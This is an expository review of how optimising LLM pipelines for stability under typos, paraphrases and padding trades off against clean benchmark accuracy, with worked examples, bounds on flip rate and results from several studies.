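# Robustness and benchmark accuracy in the optimisation of LLM pipelines

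## What is optimised, what is perturbed and what counts as stable

An LLM pipeline is a program that solves a task through one or more calls to a large language model (LLM), with fixed or generated prompts, tools and control flow. Developers used to tune these pipelines by hand, mostly by rewriting prompts until the results looked right. In pipeline optimisation, software does this work by trying many versions of a pipeline on example tasks and keeping the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, in which each task is worded in only one way. But users mistype, leave words out and ask for the same thing in different ways, so a pipeline that solves the benchmark's version of a task may fail on theirs.

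A developer can optimise a pipeline for stability as well as accuracy, meaning that the result should stay the same when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not. Doing so may lower clean accuracy, which is the share of tasks that the pipeline solves on the original, unperturbed inputs. The accuracy loss from stability is the clean accuracy of a pipeline optimised for accuracy alone, minus that of a pipeline optimised for both. Few studies have measured this loss directly, and they do not all define "stable" the same way.

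### A pipeline that writes code

A pipeline might receive this request: "Write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value." One model call turns the request into a short plan, and another writes a program from the plan. A tool then runs the program on some test inputs; for the list [8, 8, 5, 3], the right output is 5. If a test fails, a further model call uses the error message to revise the program, which is then tested again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three attempts, and the pipeline submits its current program. HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks common in this research, consist of short programming requests like this one. Their usual score is pass@1, the share of requests for which the single submitted program passes the benchmark's own tests.

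*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$. $M$ is the list of language modules (the planner, the writer and the reviser), $C$ is the control flow, including the rule that sends a failing program back for revision, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the input and output formats. The tunable parts are each module's prompt $\pi_i$ and model weights $\theta_i$.

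Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, represent the same thing as a graph, which they call an agentic workflow. Its nodes are model calls, each with a model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and its edges set the order of execution. They write the edges as program code because conditions such as "if a test fails" are hard to express in a plain graph. Their predefined building blocks include Generate, Test, and Review and Revise, so their search could assemble something close to the coding pipeline above. *FlowScout* (2026) has separate nodes for tool calls and uses edges for data dependencies as well as order.

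### What an optimiser changes

DSPy's *Optimizers*, a selection guide for one widely used framework, sorts about a dozen optimisers by whether they tune instructions, examples or weights. Instructions are the text that tells a module what to do. For the planner, an optimiser might replace "Write a plan" with a paragraph that asks for edge cases such as repeated values and empty lists. Examples are solved cases placed in the prompt. Weights are the model's parameters, which a developer can change only if the model supports fine-tuning. The guide also warns that examples learned from 50 training tasks describe those tasks and may not help with inputs that look different, while a rewritten instruction tends to carry over. It presents this as a useful default that may not always hold.

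Workflow search changes the graph too. In the coding pipeline, it might drop the planner, or run the writer three times and choose the program by vote. A developer can also train a workflow generator, a model that reads a request and writes a workflow for it. Training changes the generator's weights, and therefore the workflows it writes. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish task-level methods, which produce one workflow for a whole family of tasks, from query-level methods, which produce a new workflow for every request. A user's typing error can change the pipeline itself under a query-level method, but once a task-level search has ended, the error can affect only what passes through the pipeline.

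Most of these methods run one loop: propose a changed version, score it on examples, keep the best. In the notation of Agrawal and colleagues, the loop looks for

$$\langle \Pi^*, \Theta^* \rangle = \arg\max_{\Pi,\,\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big]$$

within a budget of $B$ runs. $\Pi$ and $\Theta$ stand for all the prompts and all the weights, $x$ is a task from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$, $m$ is the material for marking it (unit tests, in the coding case), and $\mu$ is a score between 0 and 1.

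The optimiser GEPA changes only prompts. It starts with a pool containing the original pipeline. In each round, it picks a version from the pool, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and gives an LLM the record of the run, including error messages. The LLM diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the instructions of one module. If the new version scores higher than its parent on the batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the full validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score. To pick a version each round, GEPA uses a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Its measures are the scores on individual tasks, so a version that leads on only a few tasks can still be picked. The term "Pareto front" is also used for trade-offs between accuracy and stability, but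 GEPA's front does not compare those two.

AFlow applies the loop to whole workflows. It sets aside 20% of the benchmark for scoring candidates, runs an empty template on that portion five times, and keeps the problems whose scores vary most. In each round, an LLM edits the code of an earlier workflow based on past successes and failures, and AFlow runs the result.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework that takes a program, a few training inputs and a metric and returns an optimised program. The framework is now at version 3.4.1, and the project reports over 7.5 million downloads a month. GEPA ships inside DSPy and has expanded from prompts to code and agent designs; its project claims more than 50 production uses. Zhang and colleagues presented AFlow as an oral paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and newer methods such as *A^2Flow* (2025)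 build on its formulation.

In their standard form, none of these loops tests reworded versions of a task. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier prompt optimisers mainly for judging prompts only on clean, well-structured inputs. A prompt that fails when the input contains a typo can therefore score as well as one that does not. But Khattab and colleagues allow the metric to be a program that balances several concerns, so a developer could add a stability term to it without changing the optimiser.

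### What researchers perturb

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Some common types fit this definition better than others, as the coding request shows.

| Perturbation | Example | Can the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "Write a functoin that takes a lsit of numbers" | Rarely; it can if the error hits a number or a function name that the tests use |
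| Word deletion | "Write function takes list of numbers" | Yes, if a needed word goes. Without "distinct", the right output for [8, 8, 5, 3] is 8 and not 5 |
| Synonym | "gives back" for "returns" | Yes, if the synonym has another sense, such as "clear" for "distinct" |
| Paraphrase | "Find the highest number below the maximum of a list" | Not if the paraphrase is faithful |
| Format change | The same request under the headings "Input" and "Output" | No |
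| Added requirement | "Do not use the built-in sort function" | Yes: a program that sorts was right before and is wrong now |
| Altered tool output | The test tool cuts its error message short | No, but the reviser may lack information that it needs |

Studies perturb prompts in different ways. Shi and colleagues use nine types of perturbation at the level of characters, words and sentences, and their word deletion removes only words that carry no meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes padding, which puts stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around a prompt, and augmentation, which adds a persona or an emotional phrase. Xu and colleagues combine paraphrases and added requirements with random noise that substitutes, inserts, deletes and swaps words outside the critical parts of the task. The noise rate ranges from 20–40% in the light setting to 60–80%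 in the heavy one, a level of noise that few real users' prompts come near.

A drop in score counts less against the model if the perturbation changed the question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues accept a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. An LLM judge checked 100 cases for each pairing of benchmark and perturbation. For the riskiest types (typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words), three experts also labelled 35 cases per pairing. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information, so missing information can explain very little of the reported drop in score.

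Five of Xu and colleagues' team also checked their material by hand over two months, but to a looser standard. A variant had to keep the task's core objective and add nothing contradictory or infeasible. The ban on the built-in sort function would meet that standard, although it changes which programs are correct. A generator could sensibly respond to the ban by adding a checking step, but this would lower its similarity score.

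Shi and colleagues found that extraneous characters had little or no negative effect on summarisation, simplification or classification, and often helped in classification. They then built their robust prompts using only the perturbations that lowered scores. That choice is reasonable, but it makes their results better evidence of how the prompts handle hard cases than of how they handle everyday noise.

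Studies also differ in which text they perturb. In the coding pipeline, the user's request is the task input, while the planner's standing instruction is part of the system prompt. Shi and colleagues damage the task input and leave the prompt under test alone. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, instead keep the patient's record fixed and use an LLM to write several paraphrases of the instruction. They do this because hospitals use the same model with vendor defaults, institutional templates and local tweaks. Neither test can replace the other, because a user's typos don't change the instruction, and a developer who ships one fixed prompt may care little whether paraphrases of it would produce the same outputs.

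The perturbations in this section are accidental rather than malicious. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) divides robustness into reliability and security. Reliability is usefulness in benign settings, where the model may still hallucinate. Security is usefulness in malicious settings such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants text to take over the model's instructions. Work on typos and paraphrases belongs under reliability. The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because researchers also use it for innocent rewordings that they picked for being difficult. Xu and colleagues, for example, test their generator on "adversarial" paraphrases that keep the meaning of the task, with no attacker involved. Searching for difficult paraphrases measures worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a set of perturbed versions of the same prompt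 or input. An attacker has no reason to preserve the meaning, so a good worst-case score over paraphrases gives little assurance against injection.

### Four meanings of stability

*Perturbed accuracy* is the share of tasks that a pipeline solves on perturbed inputs. Authors often report it as a drop from clean accuracy. For each group of perturbations, Romanou and colleagues report the drop under the worst one, which is larger than the group's average drop unless every perturbation in the group has the same effect on accuracy.

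*Flip rate* is the share of answers that change between the original and a perturbed version, whether or not either answer is right. Kolbeinsson and colleagues define it for one example $i$ and $K$ paraphrases of the prompt as

$$\text{flip rate}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \hat{y}_i^{(0)}\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{(0)}$ is the answer under the base prompt, $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the answer under paraphrase $k$, and the bracket counts 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. They also define a yes-or-no indicator that equals 1 if any paraphrase changes the answer. With five paraphrases and one disagreement, an example scores 0.2 by the formula and 1 by the indicator, so two flip rates are comparable only if both studies counted in the same way.

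The flip rate formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a developer can compute it without labelled data, but a pipeline can also have a perfect flip rate without solving any of the tasks. Suppose two pipelines each receive ten requests, once in the original wording and once reworded, and the table shows what their programs return for the list [8, 8, 5, 3]. The constant pipeline writes a program that returns 0 for every request.

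| Request | Correct | Constant, original | Constant, reworded | Working, original | Working, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest value | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Smallest value | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Sum | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 4. Number of elements | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Second-largest distinct value | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 6. Number of distinct values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
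| 7. Largest minus smallest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 8. First element | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 9. Last element | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10. Product | 960 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 24 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| **Flip rate** | | | 0/10 | | 3/10 |

By flip rate alone, the constant pipeline is better. This problem can be harder to spot in real cases. On a two-label task, a classifier that always answers "Yes" has a flip rate of zero, and its accuracy equals the share of "Yes" labels, which may look respectable. Flip rate therefore needs to be reported with accuracy. Accuracy is not enough by itself either, since Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that higher accuracy does not guarantee a stable prompt.

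On request 10, the working pipeline's answer changes from one wrong number to another, which counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy. Romanou and colleagues avoid this smaller problem by recording only whether each answer is right. They split the variance of these outcomes into a part due to some items being harder than others and a part due to the same item being answered correctly under some wordings but not others. The wording part is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all items, where $p$ is the share of wordings under which the model solves the item. An item's $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model succeeds under half the wordings and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The constant pipeline would score zero on this measure too. Some such rule is unavoidable for code, because two programs can differ in every line and still behave identically.

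*Structural consistency* compares workflows, regardless of the answers they produce. Xu and colleagues generate one workflow from the original instruction and another from each variant, match up the steps, and score from 0 to 1 how well their order and dependencies agree. The score doesn't depend on whether the original workflow is any good, so a generator that produced the same workflow for every request would score a perfect 1. AFlow may do something similar. Its consistency recovers under heavy noise, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it falls back on a generic workflow once the details of the request become hard to read. A low score is also ambiguous, because a coding pipeline with a planner and one without may produce equally good programs.

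*Run-to-run variation* is the spread of final scores when the same optimiser runs with different random seeds. It is a property of the optimiser rather than the finished pipeline. GEPA draws both its parent versions and its batches of tasks at random, so two runs can end with different prompts. One DSPy optimiser uses this variation: by default, it builds 16 candidate programs from different seeds and returns the one that scores highest.

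A finished pipeline can also give different answers when the same prompt is run twice on the same input. Kolbeinsson and colleagues point out that some earlier work used "prompt stability" to mean consistency across such repeated runs, not across rewordings. According to studies that Xu and colleagues cite, setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. It also affects measurements of the other kinds of variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they cannot distinguish chance from the effect of wording and treat their figure for wording as an upper bound. Running the unchanged prompt several times and counting how often the answer changes would separate the two.

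## Why stability can cost accuracy, and when it need not

Suppose an optimiser has a fixed set of candidate pipelines and scores them all on the same example tasks. If accuracy is the only aim, it returns the candidate with the highest clean accuracy. If the developer adds a stability requirement, the optimiser returns either the same candidate or another one, and no other candidate in the set has a higher clean accuracy. With $F(p)$ for the clean accuracy of candidate $p$ and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set,

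$$F(p_{\text{stable}}) \;\le\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} F(p) \;=\; F(p_{\text{accurate}}).$$

On the data used for selection, requiring stability cannot raise the accuracy of the selected candidate. This holds for any definition of stability, because the selection is made from the same set of candidates with or without the requirement. There is no accuracy loss if the most accurate candidate is also stable enough.

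Operations research uses the same reasoning. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) studied linear optimisation problems with uncertain coefficients, such as a production plan for which the planner knows material needs only within a range. Requiring the plan to work even when some needs turn out high leaves the planner fewer options, so the best achievable value is no better, and usually worse, than when planning for the expected needs. Their method has a parameter that limits how many coefficients can take their worst values at once, which lets the planner accept partial protection for a smaller loss in value. A developer similarly chooses how many rewordings a pipeline must withstand and how harsh they may be.

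Real optimisers often break the argument's main condition, that the accuracy-only run and the run with a stability term choose from the same candidates. GEPA, for example, writes new prompts from the ones it has kept. With a stability term in its metric, it would keep different prompts and could by luck find a more accurate pipeline than the accuracy-only run found. Such a gain in accuracy comes from an incomplete search.

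### Why the sign can reverse on new tasks

Developers want a pipeline that is accurate on tasks the optimiser has not seen. A candidate's score on the selection tasks is its true accuracy plus some luck, and the candidate with the top score has usually been lucky. If a pipeline's true accuracy is 85% and the optimiser scores it on 50 tasks, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 50}$, or about 5 percentage points. Among a few dozen equally good candidates, the winner may therefore look 10 points better than it is.

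Part of this luck can come from wording. A planner prompt may happen to suit the phrasing of a few selection tasks, and it will lose the points it gained there when someone rewords those tasks. Testing on paraphrases exposes the problem before selection. Suppose one prompt scores 90% on the selection tasks but only 84% on new ones, because six points came from lucky wording, while a more stable prompt scores 86% and then 85%. Choosing the stable prompt lowers accuracy by 4 points on the selection tasks but raises it by 1 point on the new ones.

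Paraphrasing does not reduce the error that comes from sampling a limited set of tasks, since five paraphrases of 50 tasks still cover only 50 tasks. A stability term based on the lowest paraphrase score can also favour a candidate by luck, because that score is noisy. If a prompt relies on phrasing that is common throughout the benchmark, its advantage will carry over to the benchmark's test tasks and disappear only with real users. The stable prompt will then score lower on the test set even though it would serve users better.

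In image classification, training for robustness can raise or lower accuracy depending on the amount of training data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the changed image. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unchanged test images, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with the full data adversarial training lowered accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit as data augmentation, in which a model with few examples learns from altered copies which differences to ignore. The effect was weaker on two sets of photographs, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes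 matters less there.

Pipeline optimisers usually have few examples, which puts them closer to the conditions in which robustness helped. But most choose among a limited number of texts rather than fitting millions of weights, so they may have less overfitting to correct.

### A choice among three prompts

Suppose an optimiser must choose between three invented prompts, each with a clean accuracy $F$ and a worst-case accuracy $W$, defined here as the accuracy under the paraphrase that lowers it most. The optimiser picks the prompt with the highest $F - m(F - W)$, where $m$ is the weight given to the gap between the two accuracies.

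| | Clean accuracy $F$ | Worst paraphrase $W$ | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 90 | 70 | 20 | $90 - 20m$ |
| Prompt 2 | 86 | 82 | 4 | $86 - 4m$ |
| Prompt 3 | 80 | 80 | 0 | $80$ |

With $m = 0$, the optimiser picks Prompt 1. Prompts 1 and 2 tie when $90 - 20m = 86 - 4m$, which gives $m = 0.25$. Above that value Prompt 2 wins, until it ties with Prompt 3 when $86 - 4m = 80$, at $m = 1.5$. Prompt 3 wins above that. The accuracy cost is therefore 0 up to $m = 0.25$, 4 points between $m = 0.25$ and $m = 1.5$, and 10 points from then on. Because the cost changes only at these two values, a developer who tries $m = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ will see no difference and may wrongly conclude that the weight hardly matters.

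The move to Prompt 2 gives up 4 points of clean accuracy and gains 12 on the worst paraphrase. The move to Prompt 3 loses 6 more points of clean accuracy and also 2 points on the worst paraphrase. Prompt 3 is worse than Prompt 2 under both conditions, and it wins only because its two scores are equal. Rearranging the formula shows why this can happen:

$$F - m(F - W) = (1 - m)F + mW.$$

When $m$ is above 1, the weight on clean accuracy is negative, so the optimiser selects the prompt with lower clean accuracy when two prompts have the same worst-case accuracy. Such a weight makes sense only if treating all wordings alike matters more than getting answers right. When $m$ is below 1, it acts like the share of requests that arrive in the worst wording, and a developer can start from that share when deciding whether a given loss in accuracy is worth accepting.

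### How far accuracy and stability can come apart

Prompt 3 achieved its equal scores by giving wrong answers. A pipeline can gain or lose only so much in this way, because accuracy and flip rate depend on the same answers. Suppose each task has one right answer, which the perturbation leaves unchanged. Let $A_0$ be clean accuracy, $A_1$ perturbed accuracy and $\varphi$ the flip rate.

If a pipeline gets a task right in one version and wrong in the other, its two answers differ, so the task counts as a flip. Only such tasks can make the two accuracies differ, which gives

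$$|A_0 - A_1| \le \varphi.$$

In the other direction, if the two answers differ, they cannot both be right. Every flip therefore involves at least one error, and

$$\varphi \le (1 - A_0) + (1 - A_1).$$

In the earlier ten-request example, the working pipeline had a clean accuracy of 9/10, a perturbed accuracy of 7/10 and a flip rate of 3/10. The bounds allow a flip rate between 2/10 and 4/10. The actual rate is below the upper bound because the pipeline got request 10 wrong both times, and the upper bound counts both errors although they make only one flip.

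| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5% | 85% |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 25% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 3% |

A pipeline with middling clean and perturbed accuracy may keep almost all its answers under perturbation or change most of them, and one cannot tell which from those accuracies alone. When both are near 100%, few answers can change, so a developer has little to gain from a separate stability term. High clean accuracy alone is not enough, because a pipeline with 99% clean and 70% perturbed accuracy must change its answer on at least 29% of tasks.

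Both bounds can fail if the perturbation changes the right answer, as deleting "distinct" changed it from 5 to 8 in the coding example. A pipeline that returns 5 both times doesn't flip but gets the second answer wrong, while one that returns 5 and then 8 flips but is right both times. The upper bound also fails if a study counts any difference in program text as a flip, because two programs can differ in text and both pass. The bound holds again if the study compares the programs' outputs on the same inputs, provided the task allows only one correct output for each input.

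### Is the trade-off in the data or in the training?

The bounds describe one finished pipeline and don't show whether another could be both more accurate and more stable. Researchers have debated this question for image classifiers since about 2018. In that work, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change, typically any that alters each pixel's value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

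Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number $d$ of weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise but preserves the mean, so a classifier that does this can be over 99% accurate. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta = 0.03$ is enough.

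An adversary who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can make the weak features correlate with the wrong label. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%. The strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, barely changes.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape. After the attack, a typical input has a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones. It looks just like a rare unperturbed input of the opposite class, one whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier must give the same answer to both, so it can be right about only one, and the attacked inputs outnumber the rare ones by 95 to 5. With $p$ for the reliability of the strong feature, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has

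$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% on both measures. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the task.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the line where its answer changes. Their example of a trade-off divides the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. The best ordinary classifier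 has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example is weak evidence about harmless perturbations, since a shift of $\epsilon$ can move a point into a strip where the other label is correct. Such a shift is more like deleting "distinct" than like a faithful paraphrase.

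Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for disagreement between the model's predictions on an image and on the most damaging nearby image. The weight on this penalty, $1/\lambda$, plays a similar role to $m$ in the three-prompt example. They trained models with different weights on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and estimated robust accuracy with a strong attack.

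| Weight $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 gained close to one point for each point lost. MNIST models lost only a quarter of a point of clean accuracy over the whole range, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

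The CIFAR-10 figures show that this training method lowers accuracy, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss is not inherent in the data. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that, for such data, some classifier remains perfectly accurate under any change of size up to $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input that moves by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so no other class is nearer.

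They then measured the distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. The smallest ratio is about three, in a set of house-number photographs called SVHN, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. All four datasets therefore meet the condition. The task in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet it, because its weak features are random and its classes overlap. Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different data.

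The proof by Yang and colleagues shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Building it would require knowing where every possible example of each class lies, and a finite training set does not supply this. The researchers attribute the accuracy losses seen in practice to training methods that either fail to make the model's output change slowly around each image or generalise poorly to new images. The most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods and improved test accuracy with and without attacks.

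*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data. Robust self-training, a method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), gets more data by labelling extra unlabelled inputs with a model trained in the ordinary way. It then trains the robust model on these and the original data. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed for this kind of explanation, noting that a perfect classifier might exist for a benchmark while actual models still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training takes away.

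### What carries over to text

Pixel distance has no good counterpart in text. Removing the single word "distinct" changes the correct program, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and leave it unchanged. Separation can instead be defined by meaning, so that no reworded version of one request is also a version of another request with a different answer. If this condition holds, a function can be both fully accurate and fully stable, because each version has only one correct answer. Faithful paraphrases meet the condition by definition, and most typos also meet it, so in principle these changes involve no trade-off between accuracy and stability.

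Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the same text can come from two requests that need different answers. "Return the second-largest value" could be a request for the second-largest distinct value with "distinct" deleted, or a complete request from a user who wants duplicates counted. A pipeline that always ignores duplicates will get the first request right and the second wrong, while one that reads the text literally will do the reverse. Heavy noise, such as the 60–80% setting that Xu and colleagues used for workflow generators, makes this ambiguity more likely, and an accuracy loss measured under it may be a poor guide to the loss under ordinary rewording.

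Fragile but useful features probably exist in text as well. If every coding request in a benchmark gives the function's name in the last line, a prompt that tells the model to look there will raise the score, but it will fail when a user puts the name first. Optimising only for the benchmark score does not penalise such an instruction. Adding a stability term would penalise it, and the pipeline would lose those points, just as robust training gives up the weak features.

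The existence result is less reassuring for prompt optimisation than for training a network, because prompt search leaves the model's weights unchanged and can only choose among the behaviours that different prompts produce. Even though some function is both the most accurate and the most stable, there may be no candidate prompt that achieves both. In that case the selection argument applies, and the developer has to give up some accuracy or some stability. The figures from image work do not carry over to prompts either, because attacks on images use the model's gradients to find the most damaging change, whereas a paraphrase study may test only five rewordings and report the worst, which is a much milder test.

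### Longer chains of reasoning

Theory about language models themselves is scarcer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They claim that more steps reduce the effect of a perturbed input but never remove it. Their theory treats the request as a vector $x$ and the reasoning as repeated application of one function, $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$, starting from $h_1 = f(0, x)$. It assumes that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output cannot change much faster than its inputs:

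$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \le \gamma \|h - h'\| + C\|x - x'\|.$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, each step shrinks the differences inherited from the previous one. For an input change $\delta$, Wang and colleagues derive this limit on the change in the output after $K$ steps:

$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1 - \gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|,$$

where $A$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change after the first step. As $K$ grows, the limit approaches $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\|\delta\|$, which is not zero.

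But the formula does not support the claim that longer chains help. The bracket equals $\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^K\left(\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - A\right)$, so it falls with $K$ only if $A$ is larger than $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$. The paper's own assumptions rule this out, because $h_1$ depends only on $x$ and the Lipschitz condition therefore makes $A$ at most $C$, which is no larger than $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = C = 1$, the bracket is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and 1.875 for three, and it approaches 2. The bound rises because the perturbed request is fed into the model again at every step, which adds new disturbance while the old one fades. A non-zero bound also doesn't prove that the effect persists, since the true change could be anywhere below it.

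The support for the claim is therefore experimental. Wang and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions (competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mix of 14 academic subjects), with 11 to 29 different instructions for each combination of model and question set. They measured output fluctuation, which is 0 when all instructions lead to the same answer and 1 when every answer is different. They also told the models to reason in an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16, and counted the steps actually written. Fluctuation fell as the chains grew longer and then levelled off. They varied the instructions and kept the questions fixed, so the result concerns prompt wording more than users' typos.

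Accuracy may explain part of the difference in fluctuation between models. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-8b had an average accuracy of 77.2% and a fluctuation of 0.097, while Llama2-7b had 14.2% and 0.475. Correct answers to the same question must agree, so the more accurate model had less room to fluctuate, whatever the length of its reasoning. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not always rise with the number of steps.

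Long chains also have more steps where an error can enter. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) finds, in theory and in simulation, that a model trained to use all its previous steps is more sensitive to mistakes in those steps than to noise in the final response. In the coding pipeline, a typo that leads the planner to a wrong plan could do more harm than one that affects only the last line of the program.

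Wang and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by a stability criterion. In a simplified model of attention, they derived that tolerance to perturbation falls as the vectors for the input and the internal state grow longer. For each question, they therefore picked the prompt with the smallest product of the two lengths, without using the correct answer. This matched or beat the accuracy of three standard prompt optimisers in all six combinations of two models and three benchmarks. The largest lead over the best of them was 4.7 points, for Llama3.1-8b on the GPQA science questions (32.3% against 27.6%). That is about 21 of GPQA's 448 questions, and the results have no error bars. The experiment did not measure whether the chosen prompts were more stable. It is weak evidence that a criterion designed for stability need not lower accuracy on the questions it is applied to.

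## How much current models and agents lose when inputs are perturbed

A perfectly stable pipeline scores the same on perturbed inputs as on clean ones, so the benefit of stability is roughly the gap between the two scores. If a pipeline solves 80% of tasks in the benchmark's wording and 79% in the users' wording, closing the gap gains one point, and a developer should give up almost no clean accuracy to do so. Measured gaps for recent models range from zero to more than 40 points. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers changed, since a paraphrase, a prompt full of typos and a request with a missing fact are different tests.

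### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench (Romanou et al.) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (science). It perturbed the inputs with padding, augmentation (such as an added persona), word-level damage (such as typos) or a paraphrase by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

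| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
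| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

In their summary, Romanou and colleagues round the largest loss to 21%. It occurred in the weakest model, Llama 3.1-8B, which fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when five quotation marks were added to each end of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than two points under the same change. Padding can hurt stronger models too. With solved examples in the prompt, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 76.7% to 49.4%.

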